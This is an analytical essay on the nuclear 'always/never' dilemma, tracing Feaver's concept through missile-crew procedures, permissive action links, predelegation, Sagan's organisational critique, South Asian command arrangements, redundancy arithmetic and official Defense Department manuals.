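# The nuclear "always/never" dilemma and its use in AI policy writing

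## What "always/never" means in nuclear command

"Always/never" is shorthand for two demands that American political leaders make of the country's nuclear forces. The weapons must always work when the president properly orders their use, and they must never go off by accident or without presidential authority. The political scientist Peter Feaver described the pair as a dilemma because a measure that serves one demand can harm the other. The phrase has appeared in scholarship since at least 1993. Writers on artificial intelligence have adopted it more recently, and it isn't obvious how much of Feaver's argument they kept.

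The "always" side comes from deterrence. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) defines deterrence as preventing an attack by ensuring that any aggressor would face unacceptable consequences. The threat of those consequences isn't credible if orders can't reach the weapons. Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, consists of the sensors, links, people and procedures by which a president receives warning, decides, and sends orders to nuclear forces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), some count 250 separate systems in NC3, on the ground, in the air and in space. The "never" side also depends on NC3, because the links that carry a real order could carry a false one.

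### A missile crew on alert

Air Force officers work in pairs, on 24-hour shifts, in launch control centres 60 feet underground (*Stars and Stripes*, 2025). Five such crews share control of a squadron of 50 intercontinental missiles. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes what would happen if the president ordered a strike. A command centre, probably the one in the Pentagon, would turn the order into a coded message of about 150 characters containing the strike plan, the launch time, codes to authenticate the order and codes to unlock the missiles. The crews would receive it within seconds. They would open a safe, check the authentication codes against a sealed card, enter the plan number in their computers, unlock the missiles and turn their keys at the launch time. The missiles could launch as little as two minutes after the order arrived, and nobody could then recall or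 disarm them.

Without a valid order, the same people must not launch, even when they expect one. In *Loose cannons*, Blair (2020) recalls a night in 1973 as a launch officer in Montana, when the Pentagon ordered crews to prepare to fire. Blair and a crewmate took out their keys and codes and strapped themselves into their chairs. They had practised so often that they could launch scores of missiles "reflexively", in Blair's word, within one or two minutes of being told to, but no launch order came, so they had to sit still.

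Several safeguards protect against an unauthorised launch by a crew. The National Park Service's *Countdown to Doomsday* describes a preserved launch centre where the two key switches are 12 feet apart, so one person can't turn both. This physically enforces the two-person rule. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* explains that the rule requires at least two screened and knowledgeable people to be present whenever anyone has authorised access to a nuclear weapon, each able to spot a wrong or unauthorised act by the other.

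A crew that turns its keys only casts a vote to launch, and the missiles need votes from two crews. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, Wiese explains that this serves both demands because a crew that goes rogue can't launch alone and a crew that refuses can't stop the others. Knight-Boyle points out that the launch would still go ahead if six of a squadron's ten officers refused.

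Some invented numbers help show why a launch takes two votes rather than one or five. Suppose each crew has a one in ten chance of being dead, cut off or unwilling when a real order comes, and a one in a thousand chance of trying to launch without one. Suppose also that the five crews act independently. The example leaves out every other safeguard. The binomial formula then gives the following probabilities.

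| Votes required | Chance that a valid order succeeds | Chance of enough unauthorised votes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | 99.999% | about 1 in 200 |
| 2 of 5 | 99.95% | about 1 in 100,000 |
| 3 of 5 | 99.1% | about 1 in 100 million |
| 5 of 5 | 59% | about 1 in a quadrillion |

Each extra vote required makes a rogue launch less likely and a failed response more likely. Requiring two votes looks like a good compromise on these numbers, but no option minimizes both risks.

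The assumption of independence is the weak point. All five crews act on the same message, so a mistake higher up can reach them all at once. Blair mentions an exercise in which Strategic Command, the headquarters in charge of nuclear forces, mistakenly re-sent a practice launch order as a real one. This is weak historical evidence, since it comes from a footnote by one former officer, who gives no date and doesn't say what the crews did, but it does show a kind of failure that extra votes would not catch.

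Safeguards can also be weaker than they look. Blair (2015) maintains that until 1977 the code that unlocked Minuteman missiles, the American land-based force, was eight zeros, and that the crews all knew it. The Air Force denied this to Congress. Blair's documents are fairly persuasive. The 1973 technical manual gives eight zeros as the normal setting of the panel, and the launch checklist had no step for entering anything else. A declassified Air Force history of 1977 also describes a programme to remove the unlocking code from the launch centres, so that crews would have to receive it from outside. The Air Force wanted to relax the two-person rule so that one officer could nap on duty, and it needed a technical barrier to compensate. The new barrier strengthened the never side, but it also meant that a crew that survived an attack and lost contact with its superiors would be unable to fire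 its missiles.

### The vocabulary of control

Steinbruner (1986), in *Managerial Demands of Modern Weapons Systems*, calls the two demands negative control and positive control. Negative control means preventing any unauthorised use of a weapon, while positive control means ensuring that leaders can authorise a mission and that forces will carry out the order. Steinbruner adds that outside observers used the term "negative control", but it was not standard military usage. The Nautilus Institute's *Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) in Asia-Pacific* makes the same distinction and includes preventing use by mistake under negative control.

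Official terms are less clear. The government uses "nuclear surety" to mean the safety, security and control of nuclear weapons taken together, though the Department of Defense concedes in a footnote that the nuclear community has no universally accepted definition. Wiese's Air Force officers use the term more narrowly, to mean preventing a launch without the president's orders, and contrast it with "positive control", which the department treats as part of surety. A Department of Defense directive forbids decisions about safety, security or control that ignore the effect on the other two.

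In nuclear command, "always" and "never" are treated as probabilities. For "never", the chance of a premature nuclear detonation before a weapon receives the signals that enable and arm it must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime in normal conditions. In a credible accident, the limit is one in a million. For "always", *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01* (Hayes, 2026) discusses a 2020 Strategic Command instruction that treats the probability of crews receiving a valid order and doing everything needed to commit a weapon as measurable.

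A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a weapon from arming or launching until someone enters the right code. It stops a thief or an officer acting alone from using the weapon, but it also stops a loyal officer who never received the code.

Under predelegation, the president gives lower commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, for instance if an attack has destroyed communications with Washington. Feaver and Geers, in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit*, quote instructions of this kind from the Eisenhower years. For predelegation to work, the commander must already hold everything needed to issue a convincing order, so people further down could not tell an abuse of the authority from a proper use. Blair reports, from conversations with senior generals and a former defence secretary, that the Clinton administration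 rolled predelegation back in about 1993, but Feaver and Geers write that the public does not know whether any of it survives.

To fail safe is to fail without causing harm. The phrase has a history in Air Force bomber planning. In a memorandum quoted by the European Leadership Network (2025), a think tank, the Air Force chief of staff described a way to launch bombers on alert with assurance that they would not continue to their targets unless specifically told to. If the bombers lost radio contact, they would turn back. To fail impotent is to fail so that the weapon can't be used when its owner needs it. The bomber plan risked this, because an enemy could make the bombers turn back by cutting off radio contact.

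Some fail-safe measures do not undermine readiness. Modern warheads contain "weaklinks", parts that are essential to detonation and designed to fail in a fire or crash before the barriers around the firing system do. If an aircraft carrying a warhead catches fire, the weaklinks disable the warhead, but hardly anyone would want to use it anyway. Whether always and never conflict therefore depends on the design, and it would be too strong to say that safety undermines readiness in general.

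### Why "always" matters

The case for "always" is less obvious than the case against accidental nuclear explosions, because it depends on what an enemy believes. In *Use of Nuclear Weapons Authority*, Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee roughly that if a rival's planners concluded that a large or clever first strike would leave the American arsenal unusable, they would have a powerful incentive in a crisis to strike before the United States could act. A safeguard that makes accidental use less likely can therefore still make nuclear war more likely, if rivals come to think it would block a US response.

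The command system is more often the weak point than the weapons are. Steinbruner wrote in 1986 that 1 to 5 percent of either superpower's arsenal would be enough to incapacitate the other's command. Blair, once a support officer for the airborne command post, remembers that a vital three-mile wire antenna tended to jam as it unspooled from the back of the plane.

This argument shows that retaliation must be certain, but not that it must be fast. Much of the pressure on the missile crew comes from launch on warning, the option of firing before enemy warheads land, which Blair estimates leaves a president about six minutes to decide. Blair considers that option unacceptably dangerous and argues that forces and communications able to survive a first strike would deter better. The military has historically insisted on keeping the option because the alternative is to ride out an attack with a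 command system that may not survive. Blair agrees that the system is vulnerable, and as late as 2020 expected it to collapse within minutes or at most hours of a first strike, but disagrees about the remedy. The "always" requirement leaves time for delay and second thoughts only if commanders can rely on the system to survive; otherwise, it begins to require an immediate launch.

### Five questions to ask of a text

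Five questions test whether a later writer has adopted all of Feaver's account or only part of it. The answer to all five is yes for Feaver's own 2017 statement.

1. **Does the author state both demands?** A writer who mentions only "never" is describing a safety rule.
2. **Does the author say that serving one demand can harm the other?** It is possible to list both as goals and leave the impression that good engineering delivers them together. Wiese's account of the voting system comes close to this. Cortino and Murphy, by contrast, call the two "outcomes in opposition to each other".
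3. **Does the author give a reason for "always"?** Without the point about deterrence, the always side looks like mere military eagerness, and a reader will wonder why anyone would trade safety for it.
4. **Does the author say who authorises use, and who might disobey?** In the United States only the president can order a nuclear strike. Disobedience can mean a crew that fires without orders or a crew that won't fire when told to, and these call for different safeguards.
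5. **Does the author treat the balance as something to adjust again and again?** The new code panels of 1977 were one adjustment. Steinbruner describes another kind, in which forces going on alert in a crisis shift from negative towards positive control, partly in ways that no central authority directs. Someone who presents the dilemma as solved has dropped this part.

### What counts as borrowing

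A yes on all five would not prove that a writer had read Feaver. The best evidence of that is a citation. Scott Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) credits Feaver by name with having "used the phrase", in a passage quoted by the blogger Milan in *Sagan on the always/never dilemma with nuclear weapons*. A shared author is about as good, as when Feaver himself, writing with Geers, uses the phrase "always-never dilemma" in a chapter on cyber conflict.

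The phrase alone does not establish that a writer drew on Feaver. The Department of Defense also has an "always/never rule", which it attributes to unnamed "insiders" without mentioning Feaver. Cortino and Murphy cite the department's handbook for their "always/never" requirement, so they may not have taken it directly from Feaver. It is also unclear from Sagan's wording whether Feaver coined the expression or heard it from people in the field. A writer who uses "always/never" without a citation has encountered nuclear talk of some kind, but could have found the phrase in a book, a manual or a conversation.

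Similar wording without the phrase "always/never" is even weaker evidence of borrowing. Steinbruner set out the competing aims of negative and positive control in 1986, and Wiese's officers describe much the same pair in their own terms. Anyone responsible for a dangerous device that has to work on demand will probably arrive at both requirements on their own. Such a resemblance is a reason to look for a citation or a common author, but if neither turns up, independent invention remains a good explanation.

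## Scholarly books and articles that stated the trade-off

Albert Wohlstetter, a Cold War nuclear strategist, described the trade-off in 1958, more than thirty years before Feaver published a book about it. Wohlstetter argued that deterrence was not automatic, and that the United States would have to pay for forces able to survive a surprise attack and strike back. *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan 2022) quotes his warning that keeping forces more alert, dispersing them and moving them around would make a deliberate attack less likely but worsen "the accident problem", the risk of a war nobody intended. He thought the added risk was smaller than the benefit, though "still significant".

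Wohlstetter names both aims, admits that one harms the other, and gives deterrence as the reason for accepting the harm, so the answer to the first three of the five questions is yes. But the warning leaves out the chain of command. A false alarm and a disobedient colonel could both start an unintended war, and a government would need quite different remedies for them.

### Forerunners in the 1980s

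Scholars in the early 1980s studied the command system itself. Steinbruner wrote in 1981 about nuclear "decapitation", an attack on leaders and command posts. Paul Bracken published *The Command and Control of Nuclear Forces* in 1983, and Blair published *Strategic Command and Control* in 1985. Giles David Arceneaux and Feaver, in a chapter of Narang and Sagan's book, cite Blair and Steinbruner on the danger that leaders with a fragile command system may feel they must use their weapons or lose them. Arceneaux's *Rethinking Command & Control Systems in Emerging Nuclear Nations* (2015) quotes Bracken's more neutral definition of command and control, which lists the facilities, people, procedures and information that a commander uses to direct operations and includes neither the "always" nor the "never" demand.

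Steinbruner's 1986 essay came closest to Feaver's later argument and already contained the substance of the dilemma. It describes positive and negative control and explains that they compete because armed forces that kept their peacetime restraints in an acute crisis could lose the war to a single attack on their leaders.

*Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (Stein and Feaver, 1987), Feaver's first book on the subject, traced the history of the permissive action link, the coded lock. The publisher's summary presents the problem as making sure that people use the weapons only on proper authority, and it names accidents, terrorists, allies and battlefield commanders as the dangers, all of which belong to the never side. *Managing Nuclear Operations* (Carter, Steinbruner and Zraket, 1987), a larger volume, covered both sides, with chapters on peacetime safety and on whether legitimate commanders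 would survive a nuclear attack.

### Who coined the phrase

Later scholars trace "always/never" to Feaver's *Guarding the Guardians* (1992), a history of who has held custody of American nuclear weapons since 1945. Arceneaux and Feaver cite its first 28 pages for the dilemma. Sagan credited Feaver a year after the book came out, and the credit has since become routine. *When the world's at stake*, in War on the Rocks, for instance, refers to the dilemma that Feaver "famously termed" always/never.

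Weapons engineers are the obvious other possible source of the phrase, since their job was to build a device that worked on command and stayed inert otherwise. Most of the evidence for this comes from Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico, whose engineers worked on weapon safety and control. Schlosser's popular history *Command and Control* (2013) links the phrase to these engineers. Sandia produced Curry's film *Always/Never* (2010) in-house, and Brewer's Sandia slides, *Modern U.S. Nuclear Weapon System Safety Design Process* (2018), pair "always" with reliability and "never" with safety. But the earliest of these three sources appeared eighteen years after Feaver's book.

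Stevens (2001) wrote *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, a history of weapon safety, security and use control, after working on them for three decades. It opens with careful definitions of reliability, detonation safety, physical security and use control, but "always/never" isn't among them. Nine years later Stevens was one of the 42 people who appeared in Sandia's *Always/Never*. The omission is weak evidence that the phrase didn't start with the engineers, and the laboratory may have picked it up from academics. But engineers could easily have said it for years without including it in a formal definition.

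The safest conclusion is that Feaver brought the phrase "always/never" into scholarship by 1992. Whether he invented it or heard it from officers and engineers remains open, and his own wording fits either possibility. Feaver and Geers write that policymakers recognised the problem early in the nuclear age, without saying who named it, and Feaver (2017) spoke of "what might be called the always/never dilemma".

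### Feaver's argument about who holds the weapons

Feaver begins with how each demand can fail. The "always" demand can fail if an enemy strikes first and destroys the weapons (preemption) or the people and centres that command them (decapitation). The "never" demand can fail if a weapon goes off through "sloppy handling, faulty design, or some other cause", in a phrase Arceneaux quotes from *Guarding the Guardians*. It can also fail if military personnel use a weapon without permission or a third party gets hold of one.

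Arceneaux distinguishes between two kinds of unauthorised use, one by an officer who subverts the chain of command for private ends and the other by a field commander who fires in a crisis to prevent a defeat. The field commander may be entirely loyal, so screening officers for disloyalty would not remove the risk.

Under assertive control, political leaders keep both the decision to use nuclear weapons and the physical means of using them. Under delegative control, lower-level commanders have working weapons and some freedom to decide whether to use them. Feaver's distinction is based on the ability to fire, which can differ from the right to fire. For example, a submarine captain may have no authority to launch without an order but still have everything needed to launch on board.

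Assertive control makes accidents and unauthorised use less likely, because more people have to be involved before a weapon can go off. It also slows the response, and if only the capital can release the weapons, an enemy may be able to prevent retaliation by destroying the capital. Under delegative control, scattered commanders could still retaliate, but military professionalism is almost the only barrier to misuse.

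Arceneaux gives signs that an outsider can use to tell assertive control from delegation. Warheads stored apart from their missiles, coded locks and detailed standing procedures indicate assertive control, while assembled weapons, few locks and room to improvise indicate delegation. Even the procedures make "always" harder to guarantee. Jordan Seng, another scholar of small nuclear forces whom Arceneaux quotes, observes that crises are unpredictable, so rules written beforehand may not fit them.

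In *Command and control in emerging nuclear nations* (1992–93), Feaver tried to explain why governments choose differently. Reliable information on the newer nuclear states was scarce, so he had to argue deductively. He proposed that stable relations between civilians and the military lead to delegative control and that volatile relations lead to assertive control. Relations are stable in his sense if the armed forces are strong and largely run their own affairs, yet stay out of politics. He counted relations as volatile in countries with a history of coups, and also where leaders have politicised the army to keep it in check.

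The reasoning is that when a country acquires nuclear weapons, some people already hold power and others might want to take it. A president who trusts the generals gives up little by delegating control of the weapons to them, because misuse seems unlikely. A president who fears a coup would be handing the country's most destructive weapons to possible rivals. Delegation therefore looks far more dangerous to the second president, even though both face the same enemy and the same technical choices.

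Feaver's other variable was time-urgency, the degree to which a state believes that its arsenal must be ready for rapid use. A small arsenal, a small territory and a nuclear-armed enemy all increase time-urgency, which favours delegating control of the weapons. Civil-military relations therefore determine whether a state delegates, unless time-urgency outweighs them. A country with a coup-prone army and a stronger enemy next door has good reasons both to keep its weapons under tight central control and to delegate that control to commanders.

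In their later chapter, Feaver and Geers treat civilian control as a third demand, which turns the dilemma into a trilemma. Predelegation shows why a separate demand is useful. It formally preserves civilian control, because a commander who uses the authority is following the president's instructions, but in practice a general makes the decision. Curtis LeMay, who led Strategic Air Command, argued in 1950 that senior officers must be able to act if a surprise attack destroyed Washington, and he later believed that he had gained this authority. In 1957 he told a presidential commission that if he saw Soviet aircraft massing for an attack, he would destroy them before they took off. This went well beyond his 1950 argument, because he would be starting a nuclear war while the president was still alive to be consulted.

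### A test in South Asia

Feaver had asked for a test of the propositions once data became available, and Arceneaux tested them on India and Pakistan. Both countries became nuclear powers in 1998, too late for their arrangements to have shaped the theory.

India has had no attempted coup since independence in 1947, not even after its humiliating defeat by China in 1962, so Arceneaux reasoned that the theory should predict delegation. But Arceneaux found that civilian agencies held the nuclear components, the military held only the delivery vehicles, and arming a warhead required two codes entered at once. For Pakistan, which had spent most of its nuclear history under military rule, the theory predicted assertive control. Arceneaux instead found weapons that soldiers could quickly assemble and move, few technical locks, and reports that field commanders received authority in advance during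 crises. Pakistan was also reluctant to adopt American locking technology because it feared the components would leave its arsenal inert. This fear clearly illustrates the always side of the dilemma, since a lock that stops a rogue officer could also give a foreign government a way to disable the force.

Arceneaux concluded that the relationship runs opposite to Feaver's prediction. Armies that intervene in politics can get the responsive procedures they prefer, while civilians who firmly control their army also keep control of the weapons. Time-urgency was not a much better predictor, because its indicators either didn't differ between the two countries or only weakly predicted the outcome.

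This is serious evidence against the theory, but the test has weaknesses besides its small size. India only partly meets Feaver's definition of stability. Its army stayed out of politics, but civilians deliberately lowered the rank of military leaders after independence, so it wasn't the strong, autonomous army the definition requires. Feaver's reasoning concerns civilians deciding how far to trust soldiers, which makes it hard to apply to Pakistan, where generals often ran the government. Arceneaux acknowledges in a footnote that the concept normally assumes civilians are in charge.

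The classification also depends on when one looks, as Narang (2019) points out in *A New Framework for Thinking About Regional NC3?*. Any state that fires a nuclear weapon must first give somebody the ability to fire it, and Narang asks when this happens. On Narang's reading, Pakistan keeps tight central control in peacetime but would probably hand battlefield weapons to their users as soon as the Indian army mobilised. Such a force is meant to "fail deadly", meaning it stays usable when contact with the leadership breaks. Narang suspects that North Korea, and possibly India, would also delegate early in a crisis. If India would, the contrast that Arceneaux measured may be mostly a peacetime one. All of this is informed guesswork, since governments guard these arrangements closely.

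Timing varies widely in the other cases. Narang counts the Cold War United States among the few states that delegated in peacetime, because its submarine crews could physically launch even if they lost contact with Washington. South Africa, which had six weapons, planned to reveal or test one if it was losing a war, to frighten Western governments into helping. It might never have given its soldiers a usable weapon. China appears to delegate as late as it can, and accepts the risk that its weapons might fail safe when it needs them.

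Feaver has since revised the theory with Arceneaux. Their 2022 chapter sorts states by whether they delegate in peacetime, early in a crisis or late in one. Early delegation, which they call conditional control, has dangers of its own. The preparations can look like the start of an attack, and the military gains influence just as leaders need tight control of policy. The handover also happens in the confusion of a crisis, when misreading the enemy is easiest. The chapter also stops treating civil-military relations as a single scale from stable to volatile. In the revised theory, a politically influential military pushes a state towards delegation, while coups, rebellions and mass protests push leaders towards assertive control. Pakistan has had both an influential army and a good deal of instability, which may be why the old scale predicted it so badly.

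The trade-off remains after these revisions. In the 2022 wording, which is more careful than the word "dilemma" suggests, measures for reliability "can challenge" safety and security, and measures for safety and security "very likely" reduce reliability. Feaver's claim is about a strong tendency, so a single device that improved both sides of the trade-off would not refute it.

### Sagan's impossible task

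For Feaver, the dilemma is mainly a problem for political leaders, who have to choose an arrangement and accept its drawbacks. Sagan treats the same two demands as orders to a military organisation. In the passage of *The Limits of Safety* that Milan transcribes, leaders require the commands to be able to destroy an enormous variety of Soviet targets at a moment's notice, on any day of the year, even after a catastrophic nuclear attack. The commands must also never have a serious weapon accident, an accidental detonation or an unauthorised use. Sagan concludes that leaders have asked these commands "to do the impossible".

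The trade-off changes what an investigator can infer from an accident. If the task were merely hard, a string of near misses would suggest poor officers or bad training, and the remedy would be better officers or better training. Sagan argues that the problems in his book reflect "the inherent limits of organizational safety" rather than incompetent organisations. The commands' safety record was worse than the public knew at the time, though better than anyone should reasonably have expected. A reformer who accepts this argument would examine the demands as well as the people trying to meet them.

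No organisation can promise literally "always" and literally "never", but "impossible" is too strong a word for every version of the two demands. Engineers in the 1950s were already working to lower standards. Stevens reports that the first weapon designers aimed for fewer than one dud in 50,000 uses, because there was only enough fissile material for a few bombs. When material became plentiful, a joint committee relaxed the goal to about one failure in 100. For accidental nuclear detonation, the requirements for the first weapons with a sealed-in core ranged from one in 20,000 to one in 100,000, and the threshold later became one in a million per exposure. These standards are difficult but not contradictory. Sagan's argument is strongest where leaders have set no such limits and keep asking for both more readiness and more safety.

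Organisations that receive incompatible orders may also settle the conflict themselves. Blair (2014) quotes Lee Butler, a former commander of the strategic forces, who recalled that official policy assumed the country could absorb the first wave of an attack before responding, but that operational planners never accepted this. They built procedures that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before enemy warheads arrived. Blair adds that Strategic Air Command made launch on warning so essential to destroying the most critical Soviet targets that presidents effectively lost the option of waiting. On this account, the president formally held the choice between always and never, but planners in Omaha had already made most of it. Butler was describing the system in retrospect and Blair had long opposed launch on warning, so neither is neutral, but Butler was in a position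 to know.

### Can better engineering dissolve the dilemma?

A critic could accept this history and still think that bad hardware causes the dilemma, since good engineers regularly improve two things at once.

Suppose a lock opens with probability 0.99 when there is a valid order and 0.01 when there is none, and that three such locks fail independently. If *p* is the chance that one lock opens, all three open with probability *p*³, at least one opens with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)³, and at least two open with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. Setting *p* to 0.99 gives the chance of opening on a valid order, and setting it to 0.01 gives the chance of opening without one.

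| Design | Opens on a valid order | Opens wrongly |
|---|---|---|
| One lock | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| All three must open | 0.970 | 0.000001 |
| Any one of three is enough | 0.999999 | 0.0297 |
| Two of three must open | 0.9997 | 0.0003 |

Requiring all three locks makes wrongful opening extremely rare, but a valid order fails about three times in a hundred. Accepting any one lock makes a valid order extremely unlikely to fail, but wrongful opening becomes more common. Both designs reduce one kind of error by increasing the other, as Feaver's argument would suggest. Requiring any two of the three locks makes both errors more than thirty times rarer than with a single lock.

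More locks do better still. With five locks, four of which must open, a valid order succeeds with probability 0.999 and a wrongful opening happens about five times in a hundred million. That would comfortably satisfy numbers like Sandia's one in 100 and one in a million, using components that each fail one time in a hundred. The designer still has to choose how many locks must open, and requiring more makes wrongful openings rarer but valid orders more likely to fail. If both risks are small enough, this trade-off is of little concern.

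In practice, designers used both parallel and series arrangements. Stevens describes duplicate components, including detonators with two bridgewires in parallel, so that one failure would not produce a dud. To prevent premature detonation, designers relied on a series of arming components that had to change state one after another once the bomb had left the aircraft. The objection is therefore largely right about hardware failures.

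It is much weaker for people. The table assumes independence, but locks, like the missile crews' votes, can share a cause of failure. Suppose a tenth of each lock's errors come from something that affects all the locks at once, such as a forged order that looks perfect. Each lock alone is as reliable as before, but the chance that all three open wrongly rises from one in a million to about one in a thousand, and the two-of-three design goes from 0.0003 to about 0.0012. Adding locks cannot bring the figure below 0.001, because the shared cause opens all of them.

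Predelegation inherently creates this kind of shared cause, because people further down the chain of command can't tell whether a commander is abusing the authority or using it properly. Three officers who each check the order carefully therefore provide little more protection than one. Planners who write the procedures that every crew follows are also a shared cause, since their mistakes and preferences affect all the crews at once.

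Probabilities may not mean anything when a person is trying to defeat the lock. Stevens puts numbers on duds and accidents but declines to do so for deliberate unauthorised use, which engineers treat through threat scenarios that "cannot meaningfully be defined probabilistically". Unlike a fire, a determined insider might look for a warhead's weakest part, and the chance of success would depend on what that person knew and how long they had. Narang notes that permissive action links were only ever meant to delay such a person.

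Engineering can also make the trade-off harsher, because leaders can use a technical improvement to increase readiness. The earliest American bombs kept the fissile core in a capsule outside the weapon until it was time to prepare for war. Stevens calls this protection "absolute not probabilistic" against everything except deliberate unauthorised human action. The weapons were slow to prepare and their batteries held a charge for less than a month, but the services accepted this because they expected a long warning before any attack. In the mid-1950s designers sealed the core inside the explosive at the factory. The new design used scarce material far more efficiently, but it made safety against an accidental nuclear explosion a matter of probability, and engineers had to restore protection by other means.

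The size of the arsenal has a similar effect. Leaders with a thousand weapons can tolerate a few duds, which is why the relaxed reliability goal made sense. But "never" fails if even one weapon goes off by accident or falls into the wrong hands, and each additional weapon adds to that risk.

The critic is still partly right, because even with the shared errors, two of three locks are about eight times better than one lock on both counts. Shared causes limit what redundancy can achieve but don't cancel the gain. Reducing errors further means dealing with the shared cause itself, which brings back the choice between always and never. If the weak point is a single order that every crew obeys, officials could require a second leader to confirm it, but this would add delay and give the enemy another person to kill. They could also let commanders act without the order, which would protect against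 a lost message but require more trust in the commanders.

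## Testimony, official manuals and popular histories

By November 2017, outside experts had proposed that cabinet officials certify some nuclear launch orders, or that the president be required to consult Congress first in certain scenarios. On 14 November, Feaver testified at a Senate Foreign Relations Committee hearing on who may order a nuclear strike. He endorsed neither proposal and told the senators that any fix could have effects that people would understand only after thoroughly exercising the system. He began his explanation with the always/never dilemma.

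By the time of the hearing, a government film and a popular history had introduced the phrase to audiences outside universities. At the hearing, the scholar most closely associated with the phrase explained it to legislators.

### Feaver before the Senate

Feaver said the government addresses the always side largely by spending heavily on robust communications and by training every level of command to offer the president workable options at short notice or after a devastating attack. He warned that design features that make the system more likely to fail impotent, rather than merely fail safe, could undermine deterrence.

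For the never side, he listed devices and procedures that guard against different dangers. Sensors inside a weapon block detonation unless the weapon goes through the expected sequence of physical effects, such as spin and changes in altitude, so a bomb dropped by accident stays inert. Authentication procedures let crews check that an order comes from the country's leaders. During the later Cold War, permissive action links protected weapons stationed near possible battlefields.

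Feaver's example of the conflict between "always" and "never" was instead predelegation, which may defeat an enemy's plan for a first strike but raises the risk that someone will use a weapon without permission or while "confused in the fog of battle".

Feaver said there was no single best balance, because the right one depends on the international situation and on technology. He also said that people had occasionally discovered that the risk on one side was greater than anyone had understood. Leaders who choose between always and never therefore don't know how much of one risk they are trading for the other, and they may have accepted a danger that nobody has noticed yet.

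Feaver said that earlier leaders had found ways to strengthen the system without making the dilemma worse, and he asked current leaders to do the same. He most favoured reforms that would give the president and advisers more time to decide. Better communications could bring the right advisers into the conversation immediately, and better missile defences could let a president wait before reacting to a North Korean launch. The missile defence example works less well against a larger rival. By Feaver's own argument, a country that doubts that its missiles would get through after an American first strike has a reason to fire early in a crisis.

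### The paradox of control

The most original part of Feaver's testimony is what he said about people. He divided the command system into hardware, software and "wetware". A permissive action link is hardware. The rules about who holds its codes and who may pass them on are what he called software. Wetware is the human element, including civil-military relations and the reliability of the people who enforce the rules. He ranked software above hardware in importance and wetware above both.

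According to Feaver, past reviews of the command system support the ranking. They sometimes found faulty equipment, such as gaps in communications, but more often found problems with rules and people. Staff had interpreted a rule in a way its authors hadn't intended, or a bureaucracy had worked around a cumbersome procedure without its superiors fully understanding the result.

The workarounds lead to what he called the "paradox of control", a term he borrowed. The more tightly senior commanders restrict their subordinates, even to the point of preventing them from doing their jobs, the stronger the incentive to get around the restrictions. The commanders may not know about the workaround, or may know about it but misjudge what it does.

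A calculation with invented numbers shows how much crews can weaken a safety rule by ignoring or bypassing it. If a new rule cuts the risk of unauthorised use to a tenth of its old level wherever crews follow it, but a fifth of crews ignore it and stay at the old level, the average risk falls to 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.28 of what it was. That is a much smaller improvement than the tenfold one headquarters believes it has made. If half the crews instead bypass the rule with a trick three times as dangerous as the old practice, such as writing codes on a slip of paper, the average becomes 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 3 = 1.55 times the old level, so the risk has risen by more than half while headquarters believes it has fallen to a tenth.

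Feaver gave no specific case. Blair's account of the eight zeros on the Minuteman lock comes close, but he describes the zeros as the normal setting, which looks more like a decision by the command than a trick by the crews.

The paradox complicates the dilemma because a restriction that makes a job nearly impossible can harm both the "always" and the "never" side, by slowing down the crews who obey it and leading the others into unsafe habits. The paradox is also an argument against reforms that add another lock or signature, unless the reformers have worked out how tired people under time pressure will cope with it.

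Feaver told the senators that the most important question is whether people would act well. He asked whether the president would understand the options, whether advisers would be available and anyone would listen to them, whether officers would recognise that an authentic order was also a legal one, and whether the people at the bottom would carry it out, given what is now known about nuclear war. These questions cover both a crew that wrongly obeys an order and one that wrongly refuses.

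Feaver discussed taking people out of the launch sequence, though he didn't mention AI. He said that this had been technically possible for decades and that every generation of strategic leaders had considered it "foolhardy in the extreme". He reasoned that people add risks to the system but also chances to reduce them. He offered no evidence for his judgement of how those risks and chances balance, but it explains why someone who cares about "always" might still keep a fallible officer between the order and the missile.

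### What the official manuals concede

The *Nuclear Matters Handbook*, which the Department of Defense revised in 2020, contains the phrase only in a footnote, as the insiders' "always/never rule". The change from "dilemma" to "rule" is important because people can obey a rule without making the sacrifice a dilemma requires.

The two demands apply together in normal conditions, above all in wartime, when the weapon has to survive the cold and shock of its flight and still respond only to the correct signals. They don't conflict in what the handbook calls "abnormal environments", such as a plane crash or a lightning strike, because the Department of Defense doesn't expect a weapon to remain fully reliable there.

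A switch called the stronglink shows how this works. It keeps electrical energy away from the components needed for detonation, and lets it through only after receiving one particular pattern of long and short pulses. Modern weapons need two independent stronglinks. One confirms that the weapon is following the expected trajectory, and the other confirms that a person intends to use it. The weapon can't store the pattern for human intent, so somebody has to enter it. Any wrong pattern locks the switch in its safe position, which prevents a stray current from eventually producing the right pattern by chance. The same feature would presumably disable the weapon if a faulty cable garbled a genuine signal, but the handbook doesn't discuss that drawback.

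In its one explicit admission, the department says that choosing a warhead's safety features involves "trade-offs in performance parameters", and that not every type has every available feature. Its example is insensitive high explosive, which is much less likely than ordinary explosive to go off in a fire or crash, but is heavier and bulkier.

Burr (2014), in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety*, describes one such dispute. In the 1980s, weapons designers and safety experts wanted insensitive explosive in the W-88, a warhead for the Navy's Trident submarine missile, because an accident might otherwise scatter plutonium or even detonate the warhead. The Navy overruled them because the extra weight would have reduced either the missile's range or the number of warheads it carried.

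The Navy clearly gave up some safety for military performance. But a missile with fewer warheads would still fire when ordered, so the case only partly matches Feaver's dilemma. It is better evidence that safety reduces capability than that safety makes retaliation less certain.

The handbook contains a closer match but doesn't comment on the conflict. Some weapons have an "active protection system" that automatically destroys critical components when it detects an attempt at unauthorised access. This would be very useful against a thief, but if the system reacted to a false alarm, the rightful owner would be left with a weapon that doesn't work. The Department of Defense notes that not all weapons have the system but doesn't explain why.

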